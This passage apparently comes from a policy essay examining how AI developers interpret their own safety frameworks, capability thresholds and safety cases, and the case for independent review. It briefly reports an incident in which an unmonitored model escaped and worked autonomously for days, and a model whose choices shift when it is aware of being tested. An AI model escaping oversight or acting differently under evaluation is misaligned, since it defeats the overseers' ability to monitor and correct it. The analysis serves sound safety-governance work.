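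OpenAI's legal framework also covers smaller harms than its Preparedness Framework. It counts any incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. Yet the legal framework's middle tier for biology is defined almost the same way as High in the Preparedness Framework. A model might help someone kill more than 50 people without reaching that tier, so a comfortable margin below High doesn't guarantee one below the legal definition of harm.

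Both companies may also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may consider whether another public model has the same capability and weaker protections when it judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't increase. This is partly reasonable because strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if attackers can easily use another. But the argument assumes the two models are equally capable, which also needs evidence. If each company cites the other's release, both may lower their standards without learning anything new about their own models.

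### Astra and Opus 5.5

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which the company's legal framework repeats as Tier 3, in two ways. It can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it said that Astra had. For the August statement, OpenAI only had to find that its tests left the question open. For the September statement, it needed positive results, such as working exploits against many real systems or one complete attack of the second kind. To claim that Astra was below Critical, it would have had to show that better tools and larger budgets wouldn't produce those results either.

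If OpenAI applies its rule consistently, it should require the same protections after either statement. Most of the known changes came before the second statement. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on 18 August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Constantin reports that OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and made its new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. OpenAI admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped during the Hugging Face incident.

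A company that rewrites its rules when a model may have reached the highest threshold can make them stricter or more convenient for itself. The new monitoring was clearly stricter. To judge the rewrite as a whole, outsiders would have to compare what the old and new versions require of the same model.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The CB-1 finding is conservative. It obliges Anthropic to protect the model, so the company has little reason to exaggerate, and a reviewer can accept the finding on modest evidence. By concluding that the model had not reached CB-2, Anthropic claims credit that lets it avoid further protections, so this conclusion needs much more support.

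Some of the biology evidence in earlier sections is of little use for CB-2. The laboratory trial with novices can't show how much a model would help a well-resourced group of experts design something new. Evaluators also can't safely build a novel weapon to check their proxy tasks. They would have to give experts harmless problems of similar difficulty and compare the results of those who use an unrestricted model with the results of those who work without it. Because awareness of being tested seems to affect some of Opus 5.5's choices, evaluators would also need to check whether that awareness affected the biology results.

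### Who should judge

Developers interpret their own rules and supply the evidence about whether those rules apply. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. In February, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not implemented the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently for extended periods), and that the model had not demonstrated this.

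Under any reading of the framework, the fact that a model "had not demonstrated" a capability is a weak reason to leave out a safeguard, because the testers may have failed to elicit it. In July, the models involved in the Hugging Face incident reportedly worked on their own for days. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it shows why someone else should have examined the claim.

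Independent review is the obvious remedy, given how much a developer gains from winning credit. The Code goes partway by requiring evaluators who are financially independent of the provider and whose conclusions the provider doesn't control. It also puts the burden of proof on the provider, which may proceed only if the risks are found acceptable. But the provider makes that finding itself, and the AI Office can challenge it only afterwards.

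A regulator that reviewed every case would need many experts. The external review of Google DeepMind's scheming case took about four person-months. If 15 providers each submitted cases on the Code's four specified risks twice a year, reviews of the same depth would take 480 person-months a year, or 40 full-time staff. The experts who led the drafting expected the rules to cover 5 to 15 providers and called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, which would be enough for that many providers. But they also warned that the Act's threshold for training computation might soon cover hundreds of models.

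Ryan Greenblatt, who also worked on the password-locked models, doubts that developers could meet a strict burden of proof. He argued in 2025 that if very powerful AI arrives soon, companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning thorough arguments that the risk of catastrophe is very low. The necessary science may not be ready in time, and a company that waited for it would slow down while its competitors continued. He therefore thinks people who want safer AI should put more effort into measures that reduce risk without promising high assurance.

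Greenblatt is probably right about the most capable models. Evaluators already lack tasks hard enough to measure some of them, and the case for Gemini 2.5 Pro received only weak support on transfer, even though that model is less capable. If regulators demanded high assurance for every release, companies might respond with long documents that establish little, and regulators might accept them rather than stop every release.

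But a burden of proof can be useful even if nobody meets it. In nuclear regulation, owners who couldn't justify a realistic calculation kept using Appendix K, and their plants continued to operate. An AI developer that can't show its model is below a threshold can likewise apply the safeguards for models above it. Those safeguards could include many of the measures Greenblatt favours. Independent reviewers would then decide only whether the developer had earned an exemption, which is a much smaller job than certifying that a model is safe.

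This alternative works only if effective safeguards exist and the developer can bear the burden of using them. That was true for ChatGPT agent, but it is less clear for a model at the Critical level, where the only adequate protection may be to delay training or release. OpenAI's pauses in August suggest that a company will sometimes accept such a delay, but the pauses followed a public breach, and the reported training pause lasted only two weeks.
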